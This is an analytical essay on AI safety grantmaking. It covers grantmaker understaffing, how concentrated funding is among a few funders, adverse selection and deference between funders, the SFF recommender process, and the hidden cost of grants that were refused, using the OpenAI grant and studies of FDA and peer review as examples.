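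He proposed training more grantmakers and letting each make small exploratory grants alone. The first grant would be easy to get but short. Renewal would depend on regular conversations like his own with RAISE's funder, and a founder who lost support would have to wait before applying with something else.

This would save a great deal of checking in advance, because a grantmaker can learn more from a few months of real work than from an application. It also limits how much a failed project can cost. It does less to reduce downside risk, since a founder can offend a minister in the first week, and a grantmaker who acts alone brings back the unilateralist's curse. The scheme suits a research project or an online course much better than a lobbying group.

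More money and vetting wouldn't have saved every project. In November 2021 Alfrink compared RAISE with AGI Safety Fundamentals, a newer and successful course. The newer course used existing materials, while RAISE had tried to write its own, and he was surprised to conclude that this mattered more than funding or senior staff. Someone could have told him this for free, and Zabel had said new projects needed that kind of help.

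### The dispute of 2026

People continued to complain about slow decisions. In an exchange about the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, someone from EA Funds admitted that the organization was much slower than it would like, but said other grantmakers were as slow or slower. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had also described its understaffing in 2023.

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving, a large funder, made the same argument as Alfrink. Posting as lukeprog, he wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that most of this money depended on a tiny number of people who could find and vet projects. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker,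 he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who had sometimes been a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He named five organizations, including MATS and Apollo Research, that he said could put an extra $10 million to good use. The fund hired people for a month or two, and they moved millions of dollars to groups like these that seemed good and short of money. He argued that either this was easy and Coefficient Giving could do it too, or it was hard and the fund was doing harm. Julia Wise pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

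Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organization might still have a gap in its budget. It might want money from other funders. It might have a worthwhile use for more money that fell below Coefficient Giving's bar. It might have found the new use soon after its last grant, when the staff didn't have time to investigate again, or it might be waiting in the queue. So the gap came partly from the bar and partly from a lack of staff time, much as Alfrink had guessed.

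Marcus Abramovitch tried to check the claim with rough numbers. He estimated that about 1,400 people worked full-time on AI safety and about 50 full-time grantmakers served them, or 28 people for each grantmaker. If an average organization has ten staff, each grantmaker covers about three organizations. Many grants are also renewals that need little review. The LTFF had handled far more grants per person in 2022, though most of them were small.

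A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as cb replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the right comparison was with the number of people who could be working in the field if they had funding. cb added that renewals also involved advice on strategy and hiring. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, and wrote that a large amount of unspent money might equally mean that some grantmakers should stop giving out money and do the work themselves.

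His ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because Coefficient Giving was trying to create organizations as well as assess them. Muehlhauser said his team increasingly identified a gap, such as the lack of a credible scorecard for AI companies, then searched for a founder and helped start the project. This takes far more time per dollar than reading applications. To free up that time, the team had closed an open call for proposals that it would have preferred to keep. Founders who might have applied lost a chance at funding because the team was short of staff, regardless of how good their plans were.

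### A bar for grantmakers

Readers wondered why Coefficient Giving didn't hire more assessors if they were so scarce. Muehlhauser said it often hired fewer people in a round than it had planned, because too few applicants met its bar and managers had little time to spare. Alexander had understood from Julian Hazell, another of its grantmakers, that candidates needed about six years of experience. Hazell and Muehlhauser both denied this. Muehlhauser named four people his team had hired straight from university or around graduate school, who had directed a lot of money in their first 18 months. A later commenter said all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

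In June a pseudonymous commenter posted what appeared to be the rejection email from this hiring round. According to the email, more than 1,500 people had applied, although Muehlhauser had extended the deadline in May because there weren't enough applications. Most of the 1,500 may have been unsuitable, and the email also covered roles outside AI. But the argument about the bar now applies to the assessors too. Coefficient Giving had a queue of candidates it was unsure about and too few managers to train and supervise them, and it preferred to leave a post empty rather than make a doubtful hire. In 2019 someone replying to Alfrink's post had guessed that the real shortage might be of people to manage, mentor and vet new grantmakers.

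Peter Slattery suggested that Coefficient Giving let more people start with very small grants and give bigger budgets to those who did well. This resembles Alfrink's plan for founders, and it would give managers better evidence than an interview can.

A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less thoroughly instead of hiring more people. Hazell replied that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders had already become less rigorous over the past year. One would expect this from funders who are short of time if they think many unchecked projects are good enough, but not if they think most are bad.

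For AI safety, the later evidence therefore suggests that plausible projects go without money mainly because of understaffing rather than high standards. The closed call for proposals and the groups waiting in the queue are hard to explain otherwise, although Muehlhauser was writing a job advertisement and so had a reason to emphasize understaffing. The evidence supports Alfrink's belief less well. He thought good organizations already existed and only needed someone to read their applications, but Coefficient Giving was spending more and more of its time looking for founders to start projects that nobody good had proposed. This is closer to what Zabel and Melchin had described.

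Aaron Scher drew the harsher conclusion in July that the field had lots of money but few strong applicants, and that more grantmakers would help only if they could create good organizations by searching for founders. He expected this to be very hard and hadn't seen evidence that it worked. Someone replied with several apparent successes, but nobody in the discussion compared the organizations that grantmakers had started with those that founders had started on their own.

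## How much power a few funders have to stop a project

If one funder rejects a project, its founder can apply to another. How much this helps depends on how many other funders could pay for the project and whether they judge it independently.

### Where the money comes from

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, has estimates for thirteen AI safety funders. Manifund, one of the smaller ones, is a website where people post projects publicly and ask for money.

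| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share of total | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 72% | $1B | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | 11% | $200M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 6% | $64M | Yes |
| Macroscopic | $30M | 5% | $100M | No |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | 3% | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 2% | $20M | No |
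| Manifund | $6M | 1% | $8M | Yes |
| LTFF, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | 0.2% | $4M | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | – | $100M | No |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45M | Yes |
| BlueDot Impact | About $0 | 0% | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | – | $10M | Yes |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the $566 million in the 2025 column, and the three largest funders supplied 89%. These figures are rough because Manifund couldn't count grants that Coefficient Giving kept private and counted some money twice where one funder gives to another. About $5 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money also went to causes other than AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Coefficient Giving's expected share falls to 54% for 2026, but its $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general,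 and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November.

Some of the funders in the table draw on the same fortune. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its giving across all causes at over $1 billion, with a little over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated that the couple still had about $21 billion to give away. In 2026 Moskovitz also joined Jaan Tallinn as a funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, where he is paying $29 million of the $63 million, and he is one of the first backers of Lightcone Commons. So a founder who gives up on Coefficient Giving and tries either of the others will partly be asking for Moskovitz's money again, though different people advise him on how to spend it.

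Only six of the thirteen funders take general applications, and those six gave about $42 million in 2025, or 7% of the total. Coefficient Giving runs open calls on particular subjects but usually finds grants through its own research. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, lets people email proposals but doesn't respond to most of them.

A large funder's refusal matters much more to a large project than to a small one. Someone who wants $15,000 for a few months of work can ask BlueDot Impact, a training organization that had made almost 1,300 grants by November 2026. An organization that needs $5 million a year has far fewer choices. Manifund gives at most $500,000 per grant, the Transformative AI Fund rarely gives more than $300,000, and the average grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round was about $550,000. A founder can combine several such grants, but without money from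 Coefficient Giving the organization will probably stay small.

Funding for small projects was also short for a while. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports that the fund made 263 grants in the year to March 2023. The fund made 20 in 2025.

### Deference and missing applications

One of the startups in Toon Alfrink's 2019 post ran into trouble even though no funder had rejected it. Three of the funders it approached deferred to a fourth, so all four possible sources of money depended on one funder's opinion, which still hadn't arrived when Alfrink wrote.

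The three may have had good reasons. A funder that knows little about existential risk will probably choose better if it asks one that knows more. But each funder decides separately whether to ask another, and nobody is responsible for checking that there is still a funder who could say yes.

Other donors may never see the project. Brendon Wong and Benjamin Pence ran the EA Angel Group, in which individual donors could refer projects to one another. In the discussion under *EA is vetting-constrained*, Wong wrote that members had referred fewer projects than he expected. He had tried to get more projects by arranging to share proposals with EA Grants, a program of the Centre for Effective Altruism, but just discussing the idea took about five months.

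Someone else in that discussion asked Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy whether it was bad that donors with lower bars might fund projects Open Philanthropy had chosen not to fund. Four years later, Linch Zhang, a manager at the LTFF, gave the best reasons for thinking it might be.

### Why a second funder should hesitate

In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), Zhang welcomed new donors but warned them about what economists call adverse selection. If a project is fairly well known in the movement and still has no money, there is a decent chance that other grantmakers have already turned it down, sometimes for reasons they can't publish. A new donor may mistake a project that better-informed people rejected for a neglected opportunity. The donor who funds what everyone else declined may just be the one who misjudged it most.

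Zhang gave nine examples, with details changed to hide who was involved. An academic wanted money for what the application called a new line of research. None of the LTFF's managers knew the subject, so Zhang asked around until he found a respected scientist in a neighboring field, who said it was a common line of inquiry there. Another application had plenty of buzzwords and some endorsements from people in the movement, but after reading it carefully and discussing it, the managers still couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary research on making AI more capable. A third applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from an academic perspective that is rare in the field. An acquaintance of Zhang's in that general area said the applicant's published work lacked rigor.

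Other applicants had disappointed the fund before. One had taken a research grant and produced neither results nor an explanation. More often the earlier results were mediocre, which Zhang thought might be the most common reason on his list. In another case, a different grantmaker told him about serious problems with a project leader's competence, in a field where that could do damage. He also investigated rumors about an applicant and found enough evidence to refuse the grant. He had in mind evidence of things like plagiarism, faked data, mistreatment of colleagues and broken contracts.

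Many of these projects later got money from somebody else. Several donors told a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it and they could do so faster. In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

This argument is strong because most of the problems could not be seen in the application. A donor who spends an afternoon on a proposal will not discover that the applicant took a grant two years earlier and had no results from it.

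One of Zhang's examples counts against caution. He had started looking into some worries about an applicant's history when he learned that another grantmaker had already funded the project, apparently without the same checks. He later followed up and was reasonably sure none of his worries had come true. If every funder had waited for the most worried one, this applicant might have got nothing.

Zhang also said he picked the examples partly for their relevance to downside risk, and that funders rejected most projects because the expected results didn't justify the cost. A donor who knows only that the LTFF refused a project should therefore mostly conclude that the LTFF thought it weak, which is some evidence against the project but not a warning that it would do harm.

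### Three refusals that are really one

Zhang conceded that well-coordinated grantmakers are more likely to make the same mistakes. If grantmakers follow each other's decisions, a later funder can also badly misread the earlier refusals.

Suppose half of all proposals are good, and each funder refuses 30% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. A project that one funder has refused then has a 27% chance of being good. If three funders have refused it independently, the chance is only 5%, and a fourth has little reason to spend time on it. But if the second and third funders just followed the first, the chance is still 27%, even though the fourth funder sees the same three refusals.

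The same invented numbers show what deference does to a founder who approaches all four funders and needs one of them to say yes.

| Funders who judge for themselves | Good projects that get money | Bad projects that get money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% |
| 2 | 91% | 36% |
| 4 | 99% | 59% |

Deference among funders stops many good projects, but it also stops most of the bad ones. A second independent judgment saves 21 of every 100 good projects and lets through 16 more of every 100 bad ones. A third and fourth together save only another 8 good projects and let through another 23 bad ones. If a bad project only wastes a small grant, four independent judgments are probably worth having. If it does as much harm as a good project does good, two are better than one, but four are worse than one or two.

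So the best remedy for one dominant funder may be a second funder of similar size that judges projects for itself. AI safety doesn't have one, since Longview gave about a seventh as much as Coefficient Giving in 2025 and mainly advises wealthy donors.

### When a funder leaves an area

Funders may refuse a project for reasons unrelated to its quality. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from some areas it had supported through Open Philanthropy, so a group in one of those areas could lose its largest funder without anyone finding fault with its work. Open Philanthropy's staff had little other money to offer, because other donors gave less than half as much through it that year as in 2025.

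When Good Ventures declines to fund a project, it doesn't necessarily want other donors to stay away. A recommender from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that Good Ventures doesn't fund some good projects for various reasons, and that in many cases it is happy for more flexible donors to support those projects instead of the groups it already funds in full. But donors need to know which refusals are of this kind, and Zhang thought new grantmakers could rarely tell why other funders hadn't supported a project. Those funders might never have looked at it, or might have refused it for good reasons, bad reasons, or reasons that don't matter to the new grantmaker.

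### Telling other funders why

Funders could solve much of this by talking to each other. Scott Alexander asked in the comments on Zhang's post why grantmakers didn't have a private chat channel where they could ask each other about applicants. Zhang said they were working on something like it. Caleb Parikh added that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been discussing applications with each other for about a year, though data protection made this hard for most applications. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, thought checking with other funders was worthwhile for grants above about $50,000 but too slow for small ones. Manifund had done so for 2 of its first 20 or so grants.

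A commenter called Yellow objected that it's odd to take criticism that is too private or too unkind to publish and share it among the only people who could fund the applicant. Yellow thought funders should publish proof of serious misconduct such as faked data, keep most other criticisms to themselves, and let the next funder decide independently.

Zhang partly agreed. He didn't want to tell the next funder that a proposal fell below the LTFF's bar, or that someone's public work was poor, since that funder could read the work. But he did want to share concerns about an applicant's character, judgments of work that only the first funder had seen, and experts' opinions on subjects the next funder didn't know. Sharing experts' opinions is the most doubtful of these. If the LTFF repeats one scientist's opinion, the next funder may mistake it for a second opinion. Another commenter wanted each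 funder to find its own expert, which takes longer but avoids this mistake.

Funders can share their approvals as well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn had paid for. Donors can see from it that Tallinn's budget, rather than an objection, limited a group's funding.

### Regrantors and small donors

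With regranting, a donor gives a regrantor a budget and lets them choose projects without asking a committee. The FTX Future Fund did this before it collapsed, and Manifund has done it for AI safety every year since 2023. If one regrantor says no, the founder can ask another, who can fund the project without the first one's agreement.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives the example of Timaeus, an AI safety research group that started in August 2023 with $143,000 from Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. It later merged with an organization called Resolution and shared in a $160 million grant, Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety. Manifund was raising money at the time and argued that a few successes were enough to prove the program's value, so we can't infer much about its other grants from this example. The example shows that four people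 could get a project started without a big funder's approval, although the money to grow came from Coefficient Giving.

Regrantors who act alone are also exposed to the unilateralist's curse. Manifund's proposals are public, so other people can at least see a bad one and object.

A founder can also skip the grantmakers and appeal to small donors. The EA Hotel, a house in Blackpool where people could live cheaply or for free while they worked on projects, did this in 2019. By March it was on its fourth fundraising post, and someone had offered $100 on the forum for the best argument against donating. Such a prize seems like a cheap way to hear the objections that grantmakers usually keep to themselves. With an appeal like this, no single person can stop the project, but small donors can't spend days checking references, so they are even more likely to miss the problems on Zhang's list.

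The hotel survived and appears under its later name, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research, in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), a list of charities that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compiled for donors. Mowshowitz had been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times by then. He told readers "You don't need my approval" and warned that he hadn't had time to investigate every promising applicant seriously and had relied heavily on rules of thumb. Donors who treat his list as a verdict are therefore deferring to quick judgments.

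### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders

Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund draw a curve for each applicant instead of voting. The curve shows how much good each further dollar would do, and software turns the curves into suggested grants. The funder decides how much weight to give each recommender.

Suppose a funder lets three recommenders direct $1 million each. One thinks a new lobbying group is the best applicant of the year, and the other two think it's useless. A committee that averaged their scores would probably reject the group, but here the first recommender can still give it some of their $1 million. A founder therefore needs strong support from only one recommender.

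An applicant who wants a guaranteed place in the round first needs a smaller, faster grant from one of about 40 "speculators", who each have $400,000 to $500,000 to give away. If each speculator independently had a 5% chance of backing a given project, the chance that at least one would back it would be 87%. A single skeptic therefore can't do much to keep a project out, even if the project is harmful.

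The recommenders may not know what other funders know. One recommender wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that they had about 200 proposals to skim and were supposed to need only 30 hours in total, but took much longer and still read no application in full. They also complained that they lacked the information professional grantmakers have about applicants, and that the fund might not be set up to deal with adverse selection. Staff replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and had divided up the detailed work. That makes the workload more reasonable, but it doesn't give recommenders the information other funders have about applicants.

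In 2026 the process also gained a stronger way to block grants. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs it, can decline to handle a grant, most likely because it thinks the downside risks outweigh the benefits. The company asked nine outside organizations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. It first told speculators and recommenders that this panel could approve or veto grants, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) calls that a miscommunication and says the opinions aren't binding. Manifund reported that the company's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that it had not gone ahead with some grants that evaluators recommended.

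Four of the nine organizations agreed to be named, including the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI. The company particularly wanted advice from groups active in the same area as the proposed grant. These groups know the most about what could go wrong, but they may also compete with the applicant for money and staff. The company shares their individual answers only with its own staff and the funders, so an applicant cannot check or answer an objection. There is no evidence that any of the organizations used the panel against a rival. The LTFF's confidential advisers posed a similar problem, though most of them were individuals rather than established organizations.

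Tallinn also gives money through the fund's *Initiative Committee*, which is much more closed. It looks for projects itself instead of taking applications. Tallinn and two advisers discuss grants with two to five anonymous voters, who can approve or disapprove them.

### New donors in 2025 and 2026

The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* remarked that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. Since then, the German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund. The fund accepts applications at any time and aims to give initial feedback within 21 days. The Astralis Foundation combines money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, but does not accept unsolicited requests.

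Much more money may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of funding depends on two stock market listings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, expected a lot of new giving from people who can sell their shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

Lightcone Commons is for donors like these. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 in the year can join, and can follow whichever evaluators they like or fund projects directly. The platform also imports applications from Manifund and the LTFF, so a founder's proposal is more likely to reach a donor who would fund it.

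Its evaluators will be familiar to many applicants. The fifteen confirmed by November 2026 include Habryka and Parikh, who both assessed applications for the LTFF, and Lowe Lundin, who heads the LTFF's successor. They also include Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, who were both recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). A founder could apply to three funders and have the same person read the application each time. If the new donors mostly follow these evaluators, founders will have more money to apply for but not many more independent judgments. Donors can also bring their own evaluators, which gives founders whom the usual people have turned down another chance.

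## Why harmful grants are seen and missed grants are not

When every evaluator turns down a founder, the founder usually gives up, and nobody finds out whether the evaluators were right. If one of them had approved the project and it had embarrassed the field, everyone would know whose decision it was.

Grantmakers call a grant that turns out harmful or useless an error of commission, and a refusal of something that would have done good an error of omission. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019 grant recommendations* (2019) list 23 grants worth $923,150, each with a recipient, a sum and an explanation from the manager who most wanted it, but there is no such list of refusals. The forecasting website Metaculus asked for $150,000 in that round and got $70,000, and nobody can now say what the other $80,000 would have achieved.

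### Two errors of the same size

Suppose a grantmaker funds a summer school on AI safety. One of the teachers harasses a student, a newspaper reports it, and the school does 10 units of harm. The week she approved that grant, the grantmaker also turned down another summer school that would have done 10 units of good, and its founder took a job at a bank. Each decision left the world 10 units worse off than the opposite decision would have. But people will remember the first decision for years, while the only person likely to hold the second against her is the rejected founder, who can't prove that the school would have worked.

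Suppose she gets a third application, for a school with a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. On average it would do 6 − 4, or 2, units of good, so it is worth funding if the money has no better use. But a public failure would also hurt her reputation, which she minds as much as another 10 units of harm. A success would bring her credit that she values only as much as 2 more units of good, because most of the praise goes to the founder. To her, funding the school is worth 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 20, or −0.8, so she turns it down.

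If she ignored her reputation, she would fund any project with these stakes that had less than a 50% chance of doing harm. Because she also weighs her reputation, she refuses those with a chance of harm between 37.5% and 50%, and she probably considers this prudent.

A grantmaker who didn't care about her reputation could still become too cautious, because she sees only the results of projects she funds. Suppose she believes that 40% of student summer schools do harm when the true figure is 10%. She refuses them all and never finds out she was wrong. If she believes the figure is 10% when it is really 40%, she funds ten, sees about four do harm and changes her mind. So she discovers her mistake only when she was too optimistic. Jerker Denrell and James March described this problem in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001) and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark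 that a cat that has sat on a hot stove won't sit on a cold one either.

Some harms of funded projects are just as hard to see, though. If a mediocre summer school discourages three people from starting a better one, they don't tell the funder. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, by a team that had made grants at the LTFF, lists two more harms that have no identifiable victim who could complain. A grant might speed up AI progress, leaving less time to prepare for the risks, or it might help with "safety-washing", which makes a dangerous AI system look safer than it is.

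Grantmakers are likely to be too cautious about unknown founders who might embarrass them and too relaxed about respectable projects whose harm nobody could trace, so it doesn't follow that they are too cautious overall.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended giving $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a respectable nonprofit research lab less than two years old. That is nearly as much as the LTFF gave away in its entire existence.

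According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), the grant's main benefit would come from a partnership with OpenAI, not from the money. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He expected to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading labs openly trying to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on reducing risk. It also hoped to learn about the field and make safety research more respectable within it.

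In its explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The explanation doesn't discuss whether the grant might bring dangerous AI closer. Open Philanthropy expected that general support for OpenAI would probably do good even without the partnership.

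The blogger Benjamin Hoffman objected to the price at the time, in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), but most of the anger came later. OpenAI created a profit-making subsidiary in 2019, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped found Anthropic, a competitor. In November 2023 the board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Helen Toner, a director who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, then lost her seat.

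In a 2024 LessWrong post, *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler argued that OpenAI was putting progress ahead of safety, and that this was the default outcome because people rarely turn down huge profits and power. He wanted everyone involved in recommending the grant to OpenAI kept away from decisions about AI safety. In the discussion that followed, he said the grant had achieved little on governance, had helped OpenAI look safe, had led people to take jobs there, and might have sped up the development of powerful AI.

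The commenter Buck replied that OpenAI being bad doesn't mean the grant was bad, because the grant was meant to buy influence over OpenAI. When the board fired Altman, traders on prediction markets thought he might well not return. If he hadn't, critics would be unlikely to call the board's influence underwhelming. Fowler accepted that he hadn't explained his premises very well, but still thought the grant had been an obvious mistake when it was made.

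Others thought the idea was reasonable but Open Philanthropy had carried it out badly. One commenter blamed the failure to keep the board seat. Wei Dai pointed out that in 2022 someone had asked Karnofsky about agreements that stop former OpenAI employees from criticizing the company. Karnofsky answered that he didn't know whether OpenAI used them and that he hadn't signed one.

Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast before the board crisis. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad in itself. But he thought OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place, and he didn't accept that it had been a negative force. He also said Open Philanthropy tries hard to understand the downsides of a big grant beforehand, but doesn't put avoiding harm above everything else.

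Settling the matter would require knowing what Karnofsky changed at OpenAI and what OpenAI would have done without him. Outsiders know neither, because the board met in private. The answer may also change over time. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the nonprofit now owns 26% of a public benefit corporation, a stake worth about $130 billion. The nonprofit gave away about $7.6 million in 2024 and promised at least $1 billion for 2026, some of it for AI safety. Supporters of the grant can cite that money in its favor, though critics can count the company that produced it as a harm.

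One criticism of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI holds up however OpenAI turns out. Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to OpenAI, and its public explanation of the grant left out the risk that the money would speed up AI development. A beginner who asked the LTFF for $30,000 might have had to answer questions about that risk.

If Open Philanthropy had refused to fund OpenAI, OpenAI might have found the money elsewhere and grown just as fast, with nobody from Open Philanthropy on its board. It is hard to believe that anyone would have demanded, seven years later, that the people who refused lose their influence. Joe Collman made this argument in reply to Fowler. He wrote that funders also gamble when they do nothing, and that those gambles mostly go unnoticed, even when a great deal is at stake. If people punish only the visible gambles, funders will choose safe grants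 and rely on nobody noticing what they passed up. He wasn't sure the OpenAI grant had been a good idea, but thought Open Philanthropy's usual failing in recent years was making too few uncertain bets.

If the grantmaker in the earlier example lost 50 units of reputation from a public failure instead of 10, she would refuse any project with more than about a 17% chance of doing harm. Another commenter suggested judging leaders by how they treated critics when they made the decision. An honest grantmaker would then lose much less reputation when a reasonable bet went wrong, and this standard would still identify someone who ignored warnings.

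### Robert Miles's videos

A much smaller grant shows what a missed opportunity might look like. In April 2019 the LTFF recommended $39,000 for Robert Miles, who made videos explaining AI alignment to a technically minded audience. The ARM Fund team says it was the first to fund his videos, while other funders were skeptical of technical communication outside academic papers and dense blog posts. The team made the grant partly to learn whether videos could work. It now counts the grant among its better ones and says Miles has reached hundreds of thousands of new people with accurate messages.

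Oliver Habryka, who wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's original explanation of the grant, thought Miles was the only person he knew in the field who had put serious effort into getting good at video. Many of his reasons for confidence in Miles were about avoiding harm. Miles presented alignment as a technical problem, didn't turn it into a fight between good and bad researchers, asked researchers which ideas needed better explanations, and didn't sacrifice accuracy for views. Habryka also didn't expect him to act unilaterally.

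A more nervous funder could easily have refused Miles because of 80,000 Hours' warnings about bad first impressions. Miles was offering to explain a fragile field to the public, and a popular video is hard to take back.

The evidence that the other funders made a mistake is fairly weak. It comes from the people who made the grant, who were looking back on it while asking donors for money, and Habryka's 2019 explanation doesn't mention anyone else's skepticism. View counts also don't show how many people went on to do useful work. Miles was already successful, too. His own videos averaged about 20,000 views, and those he made for the channel Computerphile often passed 100,000, so a refusal might only have slowed him down.

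Still, people can discuss the skeptics' judgment only because one funder disagreed with them. If the LTFF had also refused, Miles might have made fewer videos, and nobody could have counted how many viewers he had lost. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI about 770 times the amount of this grant, but no one has asked the funders who doubted Miles to resign.

### Evidence from medicine and science

Drug approval is the standard comparison. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug that injures people, the victims can be identified and may sue. Patients who die because it delayed a good drug die of the disease they already had, and their families may never learn that a treatment existed.

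A refusal is easier to judge when somebody else approves the same thing, as with Miles. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up the approval of thalidomide. She became famous for it because other countries had allowed the drug, and thousands of babies there were born with severe defects. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell made the case against such delays by comparing the United States with Britain, where patients got many useful medicines earlier, a difference people called the "drug lag".

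In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat tried to calculate how cautious a drug regulator should be. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial. They used data on the death and disability each disease causes to weigh the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, so the usual standard was far too strict. The usual standard was too lenient for prostate cancer, where the best threshold was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

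The asymmetry in blame therefore doesn't tell us which way a regulator errs in a particular case. A grantmaker who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe soon might take more risks, as a doctor might with a patient who has pancreatic cancer. But a bad AI safety project can harm everyone else in the field, while a bad cancer drug harms only the people who take it. The grantmaker also has no trials or patient records from which to calculate a threshold.

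Scientists who review research proposals usually have less to lose than a regulator, but they may still mark down unfamiliar ideas. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned medical proposals to reviewers, for 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs in total. Highly novel proposals got lower scores. So did proposals close to the reviewer's own specialty, which suggests that experts readily find fault with work they know well. The researchers didn't measure how the novel projects would have turned out, so some of the low scores may have been deserved.

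Discussion between reviewers can make them harsher. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2022), Jacqueline Lane, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues had 369 reviewers score 97 projects, then showed them scores presented as other reviewers'. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. A grantmaker who circulates one expert's doubts before colleagues have scored a project may therefore get a more negative verdict than the evidence supports.

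Reviewers don't always dislike novelty. *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy et al., 2022) examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals and rated a manuscript as more novel if its references combined journals in more unusual ways. Journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 6.5 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. But editors see finished work, while a grantmaker sees only a plan and must imagine how it might fail. The Harvard-style grant competition is a closer comparison for AI safety, but even there the reviewers were judging research and weren't asked whether a project would damage a field.

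### Looking for missed grants

The simplest remedy is for a fund to ask rejected applicants what happened next. It could choose 50 of them at random and call each one two years later to ask whether the project went ahead, who paid for it and what it achieved. At half an hour a call, this would take 25 hours. The choice should be random because people whose projects succeeded are easier to find and more willing to talk.

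Such calls would mostly uncover the less serious mistakes. If a refused project found money elsewhere and did well, the fund misjudged it but the world lost little. If it never started, the fund still doesn't know what the project would have done. The venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners publishes an "anti-portfolio" of companies it turned down, including Google and FedEx, but it can list only companies that somebody else backed.

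AI safety funders could do the same with projects that they rejected and another funder supported. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $50,000 in 2019 for Kocherga, a community center in Moscow, after the EA Meta Fund had decided against funding it. Linch Zhang followed up informally in this way on the applicant whom another grantmaker had already funded. No AI safety funder seems to have published a systematic follow-up.

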